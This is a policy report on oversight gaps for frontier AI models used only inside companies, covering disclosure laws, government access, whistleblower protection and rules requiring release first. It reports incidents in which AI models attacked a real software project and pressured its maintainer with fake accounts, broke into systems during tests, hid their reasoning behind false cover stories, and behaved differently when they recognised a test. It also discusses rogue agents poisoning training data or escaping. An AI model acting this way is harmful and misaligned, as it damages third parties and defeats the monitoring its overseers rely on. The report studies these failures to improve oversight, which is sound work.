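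By 31 December 2026, it will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It also aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance.

These promises do not depend on a release, because they have calendar dates and apply to the whole company. They also address the right sort of problem. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as wanting controls that stop models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways". OpenAI's July prototype accessed systems in this way.

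A company could meet the Accord's December deadline by signing a contract with an undemanding auditor. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and none of the published deadlines involves giving their findings to the government or the public. The Accord may therefore help companies understand their own models better without giving officials any more information.

### A British test that went wrong

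The UK AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers, and it publishes much of what it finds. Mowshowitz's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* quotes Anthropic's Logan Graham as saying that the institute's evaluation of Mythos Preview confirmed the jump in hacking ability the company had seen internally. Ordinary customers could not use that model, so the institute gave the public independent evidence that few others could have gathered.

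In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was testing Mythos 5 with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute describes the case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) and says that no harm resulted.

Trusted partners had access to Mythos 5 at the time, so it was not an internal-only model. The public could use Fable 5, but ordinary customers could not have run this test because they had neither Mythos 5 nor a way to turn off its safeguards.

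The institute then replayed the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model often said that attacking would be harmful when asked separately. An outsider who only asked the model about its values would have got a reassuring answer. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

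In October, Anthropic published its own account, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, which called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute's report came out between two and four months after the test, a similar lag to DseWiki's. But the report contained experiments that no volunteer could have run, and it meant readers did not have to rely on the developer's account alone.

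The case also shows that government testers need strong containment as much as developers do, because the institute exposed a third party's project to an attack while trying to measure the risk of such attacks.

### What Brussels can demand

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest formal powers of any authority discussed here. Under the AI Act, it can order a provider to hand over documents and information, and the Commission can fine the company for an incomplete or misleading answer. If the answers are not enough, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. It can ask for access through the company's ordinary interface or by deeper technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

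Outside scanners might be able to reach the office through the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, which can send the office a formal alert about a model that seems to pose a concrete risk across the EU. If volunteers found another message board and convinced the panel that it mattered, the office could use their evidence to begin an inquiry with legal force.

Because the Commission could not enforce these powers until August, it had to negotiate for access to Mythos. It confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on 1 June, according to PPC Land. By then Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for 97 days.

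It is less clear whether the powers cover a model that never leaves the company. The office could still ask how a developer used an internal model to build or test one that Europeans can buy. The developer would find it hard to refuse to answer, but it could answer truthfully without giving anyone access to the internal model.

### Six months inside

Suppose a developer that has signed the Accord starts using a new model on 1 February 2027, the day after the Accord's last deadline. The company uses the model only internally, to write code and run experiments, and replaces it with a better one six months later.

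| Measure | What triggers it | Would it reach this model? |
|---|---|---|
| The June order's framework | A planned release, or a developer's request to have a model assessed | Only if the company volunteers it |
| Limited launch, as with GPT-5.6 | A planned release | No |
| Export controls | A decision by officials about a particular model | Yes, but only if officials know about it |
| White House Accord | Fixed dates | Probably, through the company's own team and auditor |
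| UK AI Security Institute | An agreement with the developer | Only if the company offers access |
| EU AI Office | A model on the EU market | Doubtful, except through questions about products it helped to build |

During the six months, nothing in the table requires the company to tell a government that the model exists. An official in California or New York would probably be the first to learn of it, through the company's regular risk summary.

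The result hardly changes if the company trains a smaller product on the model's output and shares that product with partners on 1 August. Officials could then test the product from 2 July, but the original model would have been in use for five months by then, and they might not think to ask about it.

Some companies never reach even that point. In a paper, the America First Policy Institute gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, which has never released a model. The institute concludes that the government has no visibility into the company. Safe Superintelligence has not signed the Accord either.

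### Closing the gap

*Under the Radar* proposes three ways to make such models visible to the government. Agencies could interpret the order's phrase "under development" to include any internal model as soon as it matches or beats the company's best. The president could make that access compulsory. Or companies could report regularly, perhaps every month, on their internal models' benchmark scores, security weaknesses and share of computing power.

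The paper comes from the administration's own side of politics, so it is harder to dismiss as hostile to industry. Its argument about the risk from insiders relies heavily on the number of foreign researchers at AI companies, but nationality is a poor predictor of who would misuse a model.

The first option would be the quickest because it requires only reinterpreting the existing order. But the framework would still be voluntary, so it would miss the companies that most need checking. Compulsory access would solve that problem, but the June order expressly avoids creating mandatory preclearance, and the president's authority to impose it could be challenged.

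Either way, officials would have to decide what counts as a new model. If a company saves a snapshot every week and each one scores slightly higher than the last, a rule that requires disclosure whenever the company beats its best result would produce 26 disclosures in six months. Requiring a new disclosure only after each five-point gain on an index like Anthropic's would cut this to about three, including the first, at Anthropic's recent pace. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that any threshold should serve only as a first screen, alongside tests for dangerous capabilities and checks for important changes after training. These tests and checks would also help with models whose main danger is not hacking.

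Monthly reports look like the best starting point. They need fewer government testers, reveal less about how a model works, and would at least let officials know what to ask for. An agency would still need the right to check some of the figures.

### How governments heard about the incidents

Where governments' sources are known, they mostly heard of the incidents of 2026 from the companies.

Australia learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI, and the White House task force did not tell developers to disclose incidents until after Anthropic had reported the visa applications. OpenAI also sent the European Commission a report on DseWiki, but it may have arrived after the press coverage. Only the British institute did not rely on a developer's report, because the incident happened in its own test.

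So access before release did not work as an alarm, and the American framework was not designed to be one. According to Mills, the final version had no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents caused by unreleased models, even though officials presented it about two weeks after OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face attack.

### Secret findings and secret rules

What a government learns may not help others watching for AI hazards. The White House has kept even the framework's text from the public. Companies at the August meeting could not scan or photograph it, and Mills reports that they were essentially working from memory.

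The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text of the White House AI framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocates asked the president on 9 September to publish it. Neither effort had succeeded by early November. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

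Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's list of the records it was withholding, which total 60 pages. The framework takes up seven of those pages. Twenty-eight of the records are messages to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September, about which partners could have a covered model before release. The government claims, among other grounds, that disclosure would endanger national security and expose confidential business information.

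Even this list is useful to outsiders. The earliest message dates from the day before GPT-5.6's limited launch, more than a month before the final version of the framework, dated 31 July. Officials were apparently deciding who could use new models before they had finished writing the rules.

Governments have good reasons to keep some findings secret. A detailed account of how a model broke into a power company's software would help the next attacker, and a company that knew the exact test questions could train its model to fail them. Governments have much less reason to keep the rules secret. Publishing the definition of a covered model or the list of agencies involved would not help anyone attack a hospital, and it would show outside scanners which models the government was not checking.

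The public can currently infer almost nothing from official silence. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, said that if companies were building or testing harmful capabilities, "we wouldn't know". Official reassurance can be nearly as uninformative. At the December meeting, the task force and the companies repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries in cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The assessment may well be right, but the statement gave readers no way to judge it.

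Britain shows that a government can publish test results without obvious damage, at least after a delay. American officials could name each model they had tested once it was on sale. Internal-only models have no launch date, so for those officials could publish totals instead. For example, they could say that they had examined four unreleased models in a quarter and that one had crossed the threshold for hacking. This would give hospitals a reason to patch their systems sooner without revealing any company's plans.

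### Staff, politics and borders

Access helps a government only if it has qualified staff with time to use it. Repeating METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic's pace every quarter at all six companies in the Accord would take about 13 full-time specialists and would address only one question. Thirteen is a small number for a government, but AI companies compete for the same people and can pay them far more. The June order expands federal hiring of cybersecurity specialists, who can judge a model's hacking but may know little about how to tell whether it is hiding its goals. Governments can also fail in more basic ways, as Australian officials did when they overlooked the email from OpenAI.

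People on both sides worry about the political risk. Conner imagines an administration secretly giving one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election while denying it to the other's. The James Madison Institute warns that a well-intentioned choke point will eventually become a political tool. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but notes that the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate attempt to label the company a supply chain risk.

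Political use would damage hazard detection even if no official ever abused a model. A company that expects punishment for bad news will volunteer less of it, and the framework relies entirely on what companies volunteer. Outsiders would also find it harder to interpret a restriction. If the government withdrew a model, they could not be sure whether officials had found a danger or were retaliating against the company.

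Countries without a frontier developer have much less leverage. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether foreign governments could qualify as trusted partners. In *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare analysis, Conner (2026) also asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The June export controls barred any entity outside the United States from using Mythos 5. On their face, they covered the British institute that tested the model a month later. A decision in Washington can therefore end a foreign tester's access overnight.

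*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes access rules as fragmented and largely set by the labs case by case. A government's best leverage over the labs is the size of its market. The EU can threaten to fine a company or keep its products out of Europe, but Australia has less leverage because it has fewer customers.

The United States is in the same weak position with China. Its framework depends on companies wanting the government's goodwill, and Chinese developers have little reason to seek it. American officials must rely on intelligence agencies to learn about a model in use inside a laboratory in Beijing.

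### What only a state can do

Despite these limits, governments can do some work that private organizations cannot. METR had to accept Anthropic's decision to drop part of its assessment, whereas the AI Office can demand an answer and fine a company that refuses. An authority with that power does not depend on companies inviting it back, so it has less reason to soften an unflattering finding.

Governments also have classified knowledge that helps them assess some AI hazards. If a model gives detailed instructions for a nuclear weapon, a university group can see that they look expert but cannot legally hold the secrets needed to check them. A government laboratory can determine whether they would work. Governments can also use classified knowledge to assess an attack on a military network, or signs that a foreign agency has stolen a model's weights.

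A government can also warn potential victims without naming the model or its developer. The state disclosure laws provide no such warning service, but the June order created a clearinghouse, run with companies and operators of critical infrastructure, to find software flaws and distribute patches. The order also directed agencies to help organisations such as rural hospitals get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

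In the hospital example, the developer releases its model on 1 June, so officials could test it from 2 May under the framework. If they needed 14 days, as the university group did, they would discover the danger to scheduling software on 16 May. If the clearinghouse alerted the hospitals at once, they would have 108 days' warning of the criminal gang's attack instead of 78. The internal agent's break-in on 10 April would still have happened 36 days before officials knew what the model could do.

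## How much can employees reveal?

In the hospital example, an engineer at the developer could have noticed by 20 March that the new model was very good at breaking into scheduling software, 57 days before officials testing it under the framework would have found out. Whether this helps any hospital depends on whom the engineer tells. American law protects employees mainly when they tell managers or officials, who may keep the information to themselves. In 2026 the public heard from staff mostly through resignations and anonymous interviews, which revealed much more about how worried they were than about particular models.

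### Whom an employee can tell

| Route | What outsiders get | How anyone can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Report to an authority | Usually nothing, unless officials act on it or issue a warning | Officials can ask the company for records |
| Internal complaint | Nothing, unless the company discloses it or somebody leaks it | Managers and directors can look at the logs |
| Public resignation statement | A named person's judgement, with few technical details | Readers can confirm the person's job, but not most of the claims |
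| Anonymous talk with a journalist | Claims about models and events, without names | The journalist can compare sources and ask the company; readers have to trust the journalist |

An authority may get the best evidence, such as documents and dates, but the public may never see it. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's Public Records Act, according to bill text from the law firm Sidley. If the engineer told the state's Attorney General on 20 March, that office would have 21 days before the internal agent's break-in on 10 April, but the hospitals would have no warning unless the office passed one on.

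An internal complaint could work faster, because managers can stop using the model. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), the part of SB 53 that deals with employees, requires a large developer to offer an anonymous channel and send the person who complained a monthly update. The engineer's first update might arrive on 20 April, ten days after the break-in. Officers and directors must see the complaints at least once a quarter (except any that accuse them personally), so they might not hear of this one until June, when customers already had the model.

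### The 2024 disputes

OpenAI's exit agreements first made staff silence a public issue. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused in 2024 to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, even though refusing put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. The law had offered him very little help, but OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

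In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them quiet, and that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal acts, but many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and not to punish those who went public after other routes had failed.

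California has since turned part of this into law. The law bans contracts that stop certain employees from reporting catastrophic risks. Its anonymous channel resembles the one in the letter, but reports go only to the company. The law does not protect staff who go to the press.

Retaliation also remains hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her objections had nothing to do with the firing and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove such a firing was retaliation, and that this alone gives other staff reason to be careful.

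### What California protects

SB 53 gives its strongest protection to "covered employees". Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines them as employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk.

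It is unclear exactly whom SB 53 protects. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, suggests that the law's definition of a covered employee could include everyone who works on information security, since some thefts of model weights are critical safety incidents. It could also include only the few people who assess catastrophic risks, and a court may have to decide. According to San Francisco Public Press, early drafts protected any employee, contractor, board member or officer, but the final amendment narrowed this. The exclusion of contractors matters most, because they often outnumber employees in the AI industry and do some of the safety testing.

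Other employees have a narrower right. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a breach of the law, and SB 53 added new legal duties that companies can be reported for breaching. As LawAI explains, any employee can now tell the Attorney General that a company has ignored its own safety framework or made a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. This helps outside scanners a little even though they won't see the report, because a company tempted to publish a false claim has to consider that any employee who knows it is false could report it.

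A covered employee who sues over retaliation must show that her report probably contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. This rule would help the employee in a dispute like the one in January, but only if the original complaint concerned a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law.

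The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, or 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. LawAI expects an employee's own lawsuit to deter companies more, since she could win damages. But Tech Policy Press' *California’s new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections* argues that the law lacks compensatory and punitive damages, and that its many qualifications will make cases long and expensive. An engineer deciding whether to risk her job would have to pay a lawyer to find out which reading is right.

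Even a well-protected report may achieve little. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in when a company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks.

### Europe's channel and Washington's bill

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws, including, since 2 August 2026, the AI Act. It covers contractors and former staff as well as employees. LawAI says it also covers family members, which California's law does not, even though couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI. The AI Office has had an online channel for anonymous reports since November 2025. In limited cases, such as an imminent danger to the public, the directive also protects people who go straight to the public.

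An engineer in San Francisco could use the AI Office's channel too, but European rules probably couldn't protect her job there.

US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect AI staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. The same standard has applied to federal employees for decades, and according to Sayidali and colleagues, courts have not taken it to require a catastrophe. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, which also cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

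The amendment may not become law. The House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, but the Senate's 50 to 46 vote was not enough to bring its own bill to the floor, according to the government watchdog group POGO (2026). The Senate may therefore negotiate from its committee's text, in which case Grassley and Coons would probably have to persuade the negotiators to add their amendment. The bill was still in dispute on 12 November, when *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026) described a fight over an unrelated part.

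Whistleblower protection also doesn't seem to be the first priority of the groups pressing Congress to act. ARI (2026) and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September, citing "multiple whistleblower accounts" as a reason for binding safety standards. But they listed whistleblower protections among further measures that deserved attention rather than among their minimum demands.

Some staff already have another federal protection. After the Enron scandal and the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed laws protecting people who report securities violations. Anthropic has now listed its shares, so an employee who believes it has misled investors about its models could use those laws. They wouldn't protect someone who reported a danger that the company had described honestly.

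### An engineer who sees no breach

The engineer on 20 March has found a dangerous ability but no breach of any law. If the company has tested the model properly, followed its framework and said nothing false, her protection depends on her job, where she works and what she thinks will happen next.

| The engineer's position | Protection for reporting the danger to an authority |
|---|---|
| On the safety team in California, and fears that an internal agent will attack hospitals by itself | Yes, if she reasonably expects harm on a catastrophic scale |
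| On the safety team in California, and fears that criminals will use the model to attack hospitals | Probably none |
| Works on training speed in California | Probably none |
| A contractor testing the model in California | None under SB 53 |
| An employee in New York | Probably yes, with no 50-person threshold |
| An employee in the EU | Doubtful |
| Any of these posts in the United States, if Congress passes the defence bill amendment | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific |

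The first two rows differ because SB 53 counts only certain kinds of catastrophic risk. The risk must involve a model giving expert help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. LawAI points out that a cyberattack directed by a human does not qualify, however large it is. The criminal gang in the hospital example would be directing the model, so an engineer who foresaw that attack would have less protection than one who worried about an agent acting without human oversight.

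She would also have to estimate whether the harm could pass SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. An attack on one hospital's scheduling software might delay hundreds of operations without meeting that standard, and she may not know how many hospitals use the same program. LawAI worries that the difficulty of making this estimate will deter people from reporting.

New York's general whistleblower law already covers reports of serious danger to even one person, so a report that is safe to make in Manhattan could be risky in San Francisco.

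In Europe, the directive protects people who report breaches, including acts that defeat the purpose of a rule. A model's dangerous ability isn't a breach by itself. A company's failure to assess or reduce a systemic risk might be one, but it is unclear how far the AI Act applies to a model that never leaves the company.

### Four departures

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, quit in early September 2026. BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that he accused both companies of playing with people's lives in their race to build models that can improve themselves. This is an opinion about risk, although he had seen both leading companies from inside. He also described an atmosphere he had observed of near resignation, in which colleagues accepted the race as inevitable and tried to make their own work as safe as they could.

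The reaction to the resignation was at least as informative as the resignation itself. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger is well placed to know whether a plan exists, and his admission reflected badly on his employer.

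Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before explaining why on 11 September. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he reports that many of his former colleagues are terrified of the systems they are building, and that Hubinger, his former manager, means it when he puts the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%. He thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. He also warns that a company could lose control of its systems, or go through an intelligence explosion, without the public ever knowing.

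The public can check part of that last claim, because the Medicare breach took about 97 days to become public. Benton was about to join METR, so he had a professional interest in the case for outside assessors, but he was open about the move.

Josh Engels left Google around the same time. According to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026), he too was going into independent safety research and had raised concerns about increasingly capable systems.

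David Robinson's departure bears most directly on the documents outsiders read. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). On 3 October he argued in The Atlantic that the company moves too fast from launch to launch to take enough care, and that frontier labs need to be as rigorous as nuclear plants. Simon interviewed him a week later for *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

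Robinson's central argument is that OpenAI's method of releasing a product, looking for problems and improving its safeguards guarantees periodic failures that grow as the systems become more capable. An outsider can test this against public incidents. His view of OpenAI's culture is harder to test, but it deserves some weight when reading the company's system cards, because he knew how much time his team had to write them.

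These four people seem to have revealed little that a hospital or regulator could act on directly. They had far more effect on politics. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how Coxon's resignation went viral, after which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Republican senators still blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

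Expert opinion is still evidence. If people with inside information are more worried than equally expert people without it, they may have seen something outsiders haven't. But these four chose to leave, while thousands of colleagues stayed. Those who stayed may be less worried, or they may be the resigned majority that Coxon described.

### More than two dozen sources

On 24 November, Axios published *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), the broadest insider account of unreleased models so far. Its sources are more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The story mixes observations with fears, which need different treatment.

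| What the sources told Axios | Fact or opinion | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones | Fact, but vague | An assessor with the internal scores |
| The models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests | Partly fact, partly judgement | An assessor with the test logs |
| The most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" | Fact | Anyone who can compare the models' written reasoning with their actions |
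| Staff are debating whether to keep future models internal or stop training new ones | Fact | Other staff; later, the companies' decisions |
| Executives may choose profit over safety | Opinion | Nobody yet |

The first claim is hard to interpret. METR's data showed an average gap of about five points at Anthropic up to late September, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from an unreleased version of Claude. "Far more powerful" could mean that the gap has grown since then, or it could be a dramatic description of the same gap.

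The claim about hidden reasoning matters most for horizon scanning. OpenAI has promised to monitor its models' reasoning much more heavily, and a model that writes a false account of what it is doing could defeat that safeguard. METR, which read the raw reasoning of internal models at four companies early in the year, could test the claim by looking for false accounts if the companies let it repeat the exercise. For now, outsiders don't know how often models write them or whether they do so in ordinary work.

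Both companies replied on the record. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic agreed that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and disclosed that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security. A company is unlikely to invent a costly delay, so the disclosure supports the sources' claim that there was a real problem, though it doesn't confirm the details.

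Two dozen sources sound like overwhelming evidence, but much depends on whether they saw the same thing separately. Imagine a reader who thinks there is a 10% chance that a model hides its reasoning, and witnesses who are each twice as likely to report this if it is true. Five independent witnesses would change the odds from 1:9 to

(1 × 2^5) : 9 = 32 : 9

which is a probability of 78%. If all five had heard it from one colleague, the odds would be only 2:9, or 18%. People at the same company eat lunch together and read the same internal messages, so the truth is probably somewhere between these cases. Axios could help readers by reporting how many sources had seen each behaviour themselves.

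### Why insiders stay vague

Few employees know everything about a hazard. An engineer who sees a model's hacking score may not know whether the company's agents can reach the internet, and the newest model may be available only to a small team. Employees with the same information can still disagree, as METR found when it asked Anthropic's researchers how much of their acceleration came from AI. An honest employee can therefore overstate or understate the hazard.

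Confidentiality terms discourage employees from revealing the most useful details. SB 53 overrides these terms for protected reports, but employees can still lose their jobs for talking to a journalist. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Outsiders can't tell from this whether the three were trying to warn anyone, but the dismissals may make their former colleagues more cautious either way.

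Financial interests also discourage employees from speaking out. Kokotajlo was willing to risk nearly $2 million, but most people with a mortgage would hesitate. Owning shares can also distort what employees do reveal, because a rumour that the next model is astonishingly powerful may raise the company's value. Even sincere warnings about dangerous capabilities could help to advertise them.

Safety-minded staff also have reason to keep quiet because they don't want to help a less careful rival. METR acknowledged in January 2025 that secrecy also gives some protection against theft, while calling for much stronger whistleblower protections at the labs. But an engineer could often describe the hazard without the method. For example, a rival would learn very little about how to train such a model from hearing that "the model broke into 14 of the 20 hospital systems we copied."

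A statement like that is also much easier to check than a general warning such as "our models are becoming dangerous." A company can answer the general warning by saying that it takes safety seriously, and most do. The specific statement implies a test, a date and a log that somebody can ask to see. The company would also have to be careful about denying it, because SB 53 bans materially false statements.

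When accounts conflict, as they did over whether OpenAI's lawyers had discouraged an investigation of the wiki posts, outsiders may be unable to tell who is right. Emails and meeting notes could settle the question, but only the company or an authority with legal powers can get them.

### Should worried staff leave?

On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio (2026), whose research helped to create modern AI, urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He argues in the newsletter Transformer that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the argument that each company must win because its rivals would behave worse, and he doesn't expect governments to regulate in time. He wants researchers to work at organisations such as LawZero, the nonprofit he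 founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have just backed LawZero with more than $200 million.

Bengio accepts that employees have real reasons to stay at the labs, including access to far more information than the public has. For outside scanners, losing people with that access is the main drawback of his advice to leave. Suppose 40 employees can see a hazard and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^40, or 87%. If 30 of them leave, it falls to 40%. It could fall further, because the people most willing to follow Bengio's advice are probably also the most willing to report.

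Former employees' knowledge also goes out of date. At Anthropic's recent pace, its best model would gain about 14 points in six months. A researcher who left in September could therefore still describe the company's culture in March but would know little about its newest model.

Bengio's position has arguments in its favor even if the only aim is to inform outsiders. Coxon's account suggests that many worried employees never speak up, and those who stay silent add nothing to public knowledge. People who leave no longer depend on the company for their salary, though their confidentiality agreements usually still bind them. A well-known resignation can also get attention that an internal complaint would not.

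What people can see after leaving a frontier company depends largely on where they go next. A researcher who joins an outside assessor, as Benton did, may get to see the logs of several frontier companies, while one who moves to LawZero may do valuable work on safer AI but will no longer see such logs.

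## Would requiring public release before internal use restore the lost signals?

Outsiders can learn about a model kept inside a company through disclosure laws, assessors, officials and employees. A more direct rule would stop a company from using a new model in its own research until the public can use it too. This would restore much of the lost evidence about capability, but it would reveal very little about how the company uses its models or what has gone wrong with them.

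### Three proposed rules

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for a law on frontier AI. One of them, as quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), would impose a waiting period before a company could use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve the capabilities of future models. The period would last "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and a qualified agency could increase it substantially. This wording doesn't require a release, so a company could keep the model secret for 90 days and then use it to build its successor.

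Patel, a podcaster, proposed an amendment on 2 December, two days after Amodei's essay came out. It would bar a company from using a model to build its successor until the model had been available to the public for at least 90 days. The company would not have to release every model, and it could take time before a release to build safeguards against bioweapons and cyberattacks. The public version could refuse to do frontier AI research. Under this rule, Anthropic could use Mythos for AI research only if Fable was also available to the public.

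Brinton had suggested a simpler rule on 24 November, under which companies could use only publicly released models for internal research and development. It has no waiting period, so companies could begin research with a new model on the day it is released. Brinton doesn't think the rule would slow AI development enough by itself, but argues that it is clear, would not cripple the companies' revenue and would let the United States keep its lead over China.

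Anthropic has volunteered to follow a much shorter version of Amodei's rule. It will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models' capabilities. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls this hopelessly inadequate. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company also delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment. Outsiders can't independently confirm either step.

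### How much warning each rule would give

In the hospital example, the internal agent broke out during an exercise. None of these rules would have changed that, because they restrict AI research but presumably still allow the tests a company needs to run before selling a model.

Suppose instead that the agent was doing AI research and broke into the hospital 40 days after starting that work. The company's dates are the same, and the university group still makes its discovery on 15 June.

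| Rule | Research use begins | Break-in | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 March | 10 April | −66 days |
| Anthropic's 14 days | 15 March | 24 April | −52 days |
| Amodei's wait, 60 days | 30 April | 9 June | −6 days |
| Amodei's wait, 90 days | 30 May | 9 July | 24 days |
| Brinton's rule | 1 June | 11 July | 26 days |
| Patel's rule | 30 August | 9 October | 116 days |

Brinton's rule and Amodei's 90-day wait give similar results here only because the company releases the model after three months. If it never released the model, Amodei's wait would give outsiders no warning, while the other two rules would permanently keep the model out of research.

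Patel's rule would probably also lead companies to release models sooner, because they would lose a week of research with their best model for each week they delayed. This would offset the incentive to keep models internal that government restrictions on released models now create.

Patel's rule could delay a company's own research considerably. If Fable 5 counts as the public version of the Mythos models, the rule would have kept Anthropic from using Mythos Preview in its AI research until at least 7 September, 195 days after staff first got it. The government's withdrawal of Fable 5 in June might have delayed this until late September. Under the rule, an order against a product could therefore hold up a company's research as well as its sales.

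Requiring public release first would help outside observers mainly by making the best public model a rough upper limit on the capability of the models doing AI research. Today it is only a lower limit, because the company may be using a much better model internally. The company could still get more out of its internal copy by removing the safeguards or giving it better tools.

A waiting period would slow AI development less than one might expect, because researchers can keep using the last model to have finished its wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and found that Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by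 about two months, with wide uncertainty.

The exemption for tests matters more to hazard detection than the length of the wait. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while taking a hacking test, and Anthropic's three break-ins also happened during tests. Strictly enforcing any of these rules would probably not have prevented these incidents.

### Patel's argument

Patel expects companies to reply that their best models are too dangerous to release. His answer goes roughly like this:

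1. A company might fear that a determined user could talk a model into helping with a bioweapon, and that the monitors reading the model's reasoning would miss it.
2. Monitors that miss this could also miss rogue agents inside the company's data centre, which might be poisoning the next model's training data or leaving ways for it to escape.
3. The second failure is worse, because the next model will have all the dangerous abilities of the current one and some new ones.
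4. A company must therefore solve every problem of public release anyway before it can safely let a model build its successor.
5. Since it has to do that work, it should release the model first. Researchers could then improve alignment using what they learned from public use, the public and governments would see how capable AI had become, and no company could build up a large secret lead.

Mills quotes Anthropic as accepting part of this: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company added that its responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models. That supports strong internal safeguards, but it doesn't mean the company must release the model.

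Companies do seem to hold internal use to a lower standard. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports that the AI research fellows Alan Chan and Sam Manning warn that in many cases companies have not deployed internal safeguards. OpenAI, for example, ran its July tests with reduced safeguards.

### Is a model that is unsafe for the public also unsafe for research?

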